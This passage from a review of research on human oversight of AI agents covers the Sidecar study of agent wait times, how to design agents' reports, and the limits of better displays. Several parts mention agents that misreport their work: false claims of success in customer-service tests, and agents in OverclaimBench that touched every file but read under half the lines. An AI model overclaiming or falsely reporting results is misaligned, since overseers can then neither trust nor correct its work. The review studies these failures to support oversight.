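The reviewers also found no direct way to measure whether someone knows the current mode. Researchers instead use questionnaires about general awareness, watch how people react to a change, or track their eyes. Eye-tracking can show that a driver looked at the word "assist", but not that the driver understood who was meant to steer. Most of the studies were done in simulators or laboratories. The reviewers found only one long-term study of ordinary use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months, so it is hard to tell whether a new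 display would still help once people had stopped noticing it.

The review's most promising suggestion is to predict when the user and the machine are likely to come into conflict and give a detailed warning only then, so that the permanent display could stay simple. With a coding agent, for example, the software might detect that a user who normally approves each deletion has asked for a cleanup while the agent is set to act without asking. It could then display that setting prominently. But predicting conflicts requires a good model of both the user and the machine, and if the software missed one, the user would have only the simple display.

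### Using the time while an agent works

Many agent runs last only a minute or two, which is awkward for the overseer. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Most said they often watched an agent to catch its mistakes, but that this felt like wasted time and the trace was hard to follow. Those who switched to something else often lost track of the task.

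The researchers built Sidecar, a panel that sits beside the agent's chat. It lists decisions the agent has made that the user didn't specify, such as the formula it chose to calculate how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests ideas to explore and lets the user ask questions without interrupting the agent. The panel can't change the work.

Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and another without it, either making short videos or building small web tools. The typical wait was just over a minute in both conditions.

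| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Median rating of involvement (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Median rating of mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants said they discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, when it was easier to correct. One realised that the agent was building the wrong sort of game, and intervened. Without the panel, the same person hadn't really understood what the agent was doing until the tool was finished.

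Participants welcomed some of the extra mental effort because it went into thinking about their own task. But they also had to interpret the suggestions and connect them to what the agent was doing. They found it tiring to get suggestions too often, or suggestions about steps too far ahead. One designer with no coding background was shown algorithm decisions that she had deliberately left to the agent.

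The experiment didn't measure whether people found more errors in the finished work. Many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat. If Sidecar's list left out a bad decision, someone who relied on it might be less likely to notice than someone who had looked at the code. The sessions were also short, and five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest.

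### Comparing four design options

These results give some guidance on four features that designers could add to an agent's report, but researchers have directly tested only some of them.

| Design option | Tests with people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence beside each claim | The trace and approval studies | More time than a bare prompt, and possibly false confidence |
| Coverage shown as a count | A count of requirements, but only as part of a larger interface | A misleading total if the agent chose what to count |
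| Separate marks for "unknown" and "not checked" | "Unknown" only, as part of a larger interface | Extra labels to learn, and readers who take a mark as good news |
| Prompts during the agent's waits | Sidecar, but not for error detection | Higher mental demand |

Putting evidence beside each claim has the best support, but its benefit may depend on where the evidence comes from. Unsafe approvals fell in the approval study, where the evidence came from a separate record, though the links may not have caused the drop. People caught no more errors in the trace study, where the marks came from the agent's own account. The two studies differed in too many ways to prove that the source made the difference. Even so, a designer who has to choose should put a recorded test result beside "All tests pass" rather than the agent's explanation of why they passed. An automated check for unfaithful reports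 could flag claims that have no evidence.

Readers may also treat the presence of evidence as a reason to believe a claim. In the second trace study, some participants accepted wrong answers because they saw supporting material for every criterion they could think of. Others didn't open all the screenshots when there were several. One link to the line that settles the claim would probably be more useful than five links to pages that mention the same subject.

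A coverage count is much quicker to read. "Opened 41 of 100 files" takes a second or two, and ordinary software can produce it from the agent's tool calls. It would contradict a false claim of a full review. The interface in the third trace study counted requirements instead, which is weaker because "Five of five requirements met" looks complete even if the agent overlooked a sixth. One participant in that study worried that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should.

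A file count can also mislead, since some agents in OverclaimBench touched every file but read less than half the lines. Counting lines would help, though no count can show how carefully an agent considered what it read.

The formal test would separate "unknown", for a check that ran but reached no verdict, from "not checked", because the two require different next steps. Participants in the second trace study asked for help understanding when and why the agent hadn't found something, and one preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. The researchers added a yellow question mark in the next study in response to such comments, but did not test it separately.

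The words alone may not be enough. The clinicians in the earlier experiment left as many conditions untreated when an AI withheld its rating as when it gave a wrong one. A mark that names the next step, such as "Not checked: run the tests before accepting", might be harder to mistake for reassurance, but this needs testing. Software could instead block every action with an unknown result, which would avoid the misreading but also stop some legitimate work.

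Prompts during waits work best for decisions that the user can still easily change, such as which of two designs to build. They work less well for checking the result, since the agent may change it again before finishing. They also take up time that the overseer could use to rest or do other work. Pu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting users choose what kinds of prompts they see and how often.

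### When a better display isn't enough

All these designs depend on the overseer having time to read and some way to check what they read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that better tools and greater transparency are necessary but not enough to make oversight work. An overseer may be tired after hours of approvals, lack the relevant expertise, or have a manager who rewards speed. They also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills needed for oversight, so the problem could get worse with experience.

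The argument about lost skills is less certain, since much of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The argument about time doesn't depend on it. At 33 seconds each, 100 approvals with the linked prompt would take 55 minutes. If an employer allows ten minutes, the overseer has only six seconds for each and will probably read little more than the first line. Adding another field to the prompt would then make this worse.

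Overseers also need access to the evidence behind a report. If an agent reports that it has deleted a customer's data from a company's servers, an overseer who isn't allowed to look at those servers has to take the agent's word for it, however clear the report is. In the customer-service tests described earlier, false reports of success were much rarer in the telecom tasks, where customers could check their own phones. If an overseer can't have direct access, an independent monitor can supply some of the missing evidence, but somebody still has to be able to check the monitor.

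Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose change the overseer's job rather than the display. They include breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and making sure the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from its approval. These changes take staff time, and the paper doesn't test how much they would improve the oversight of agents.

The paper also suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. A company could use the results to learn whether a new display works for its own staff at the end of a long day, which a one-hour experiment with volunteers can't show. But it could also use them to rank or punish employees, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance. Staff who know managers are counting missed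 errors may start rejecting anything that looks unusual, so the company would also need to track wrongly rejected work.
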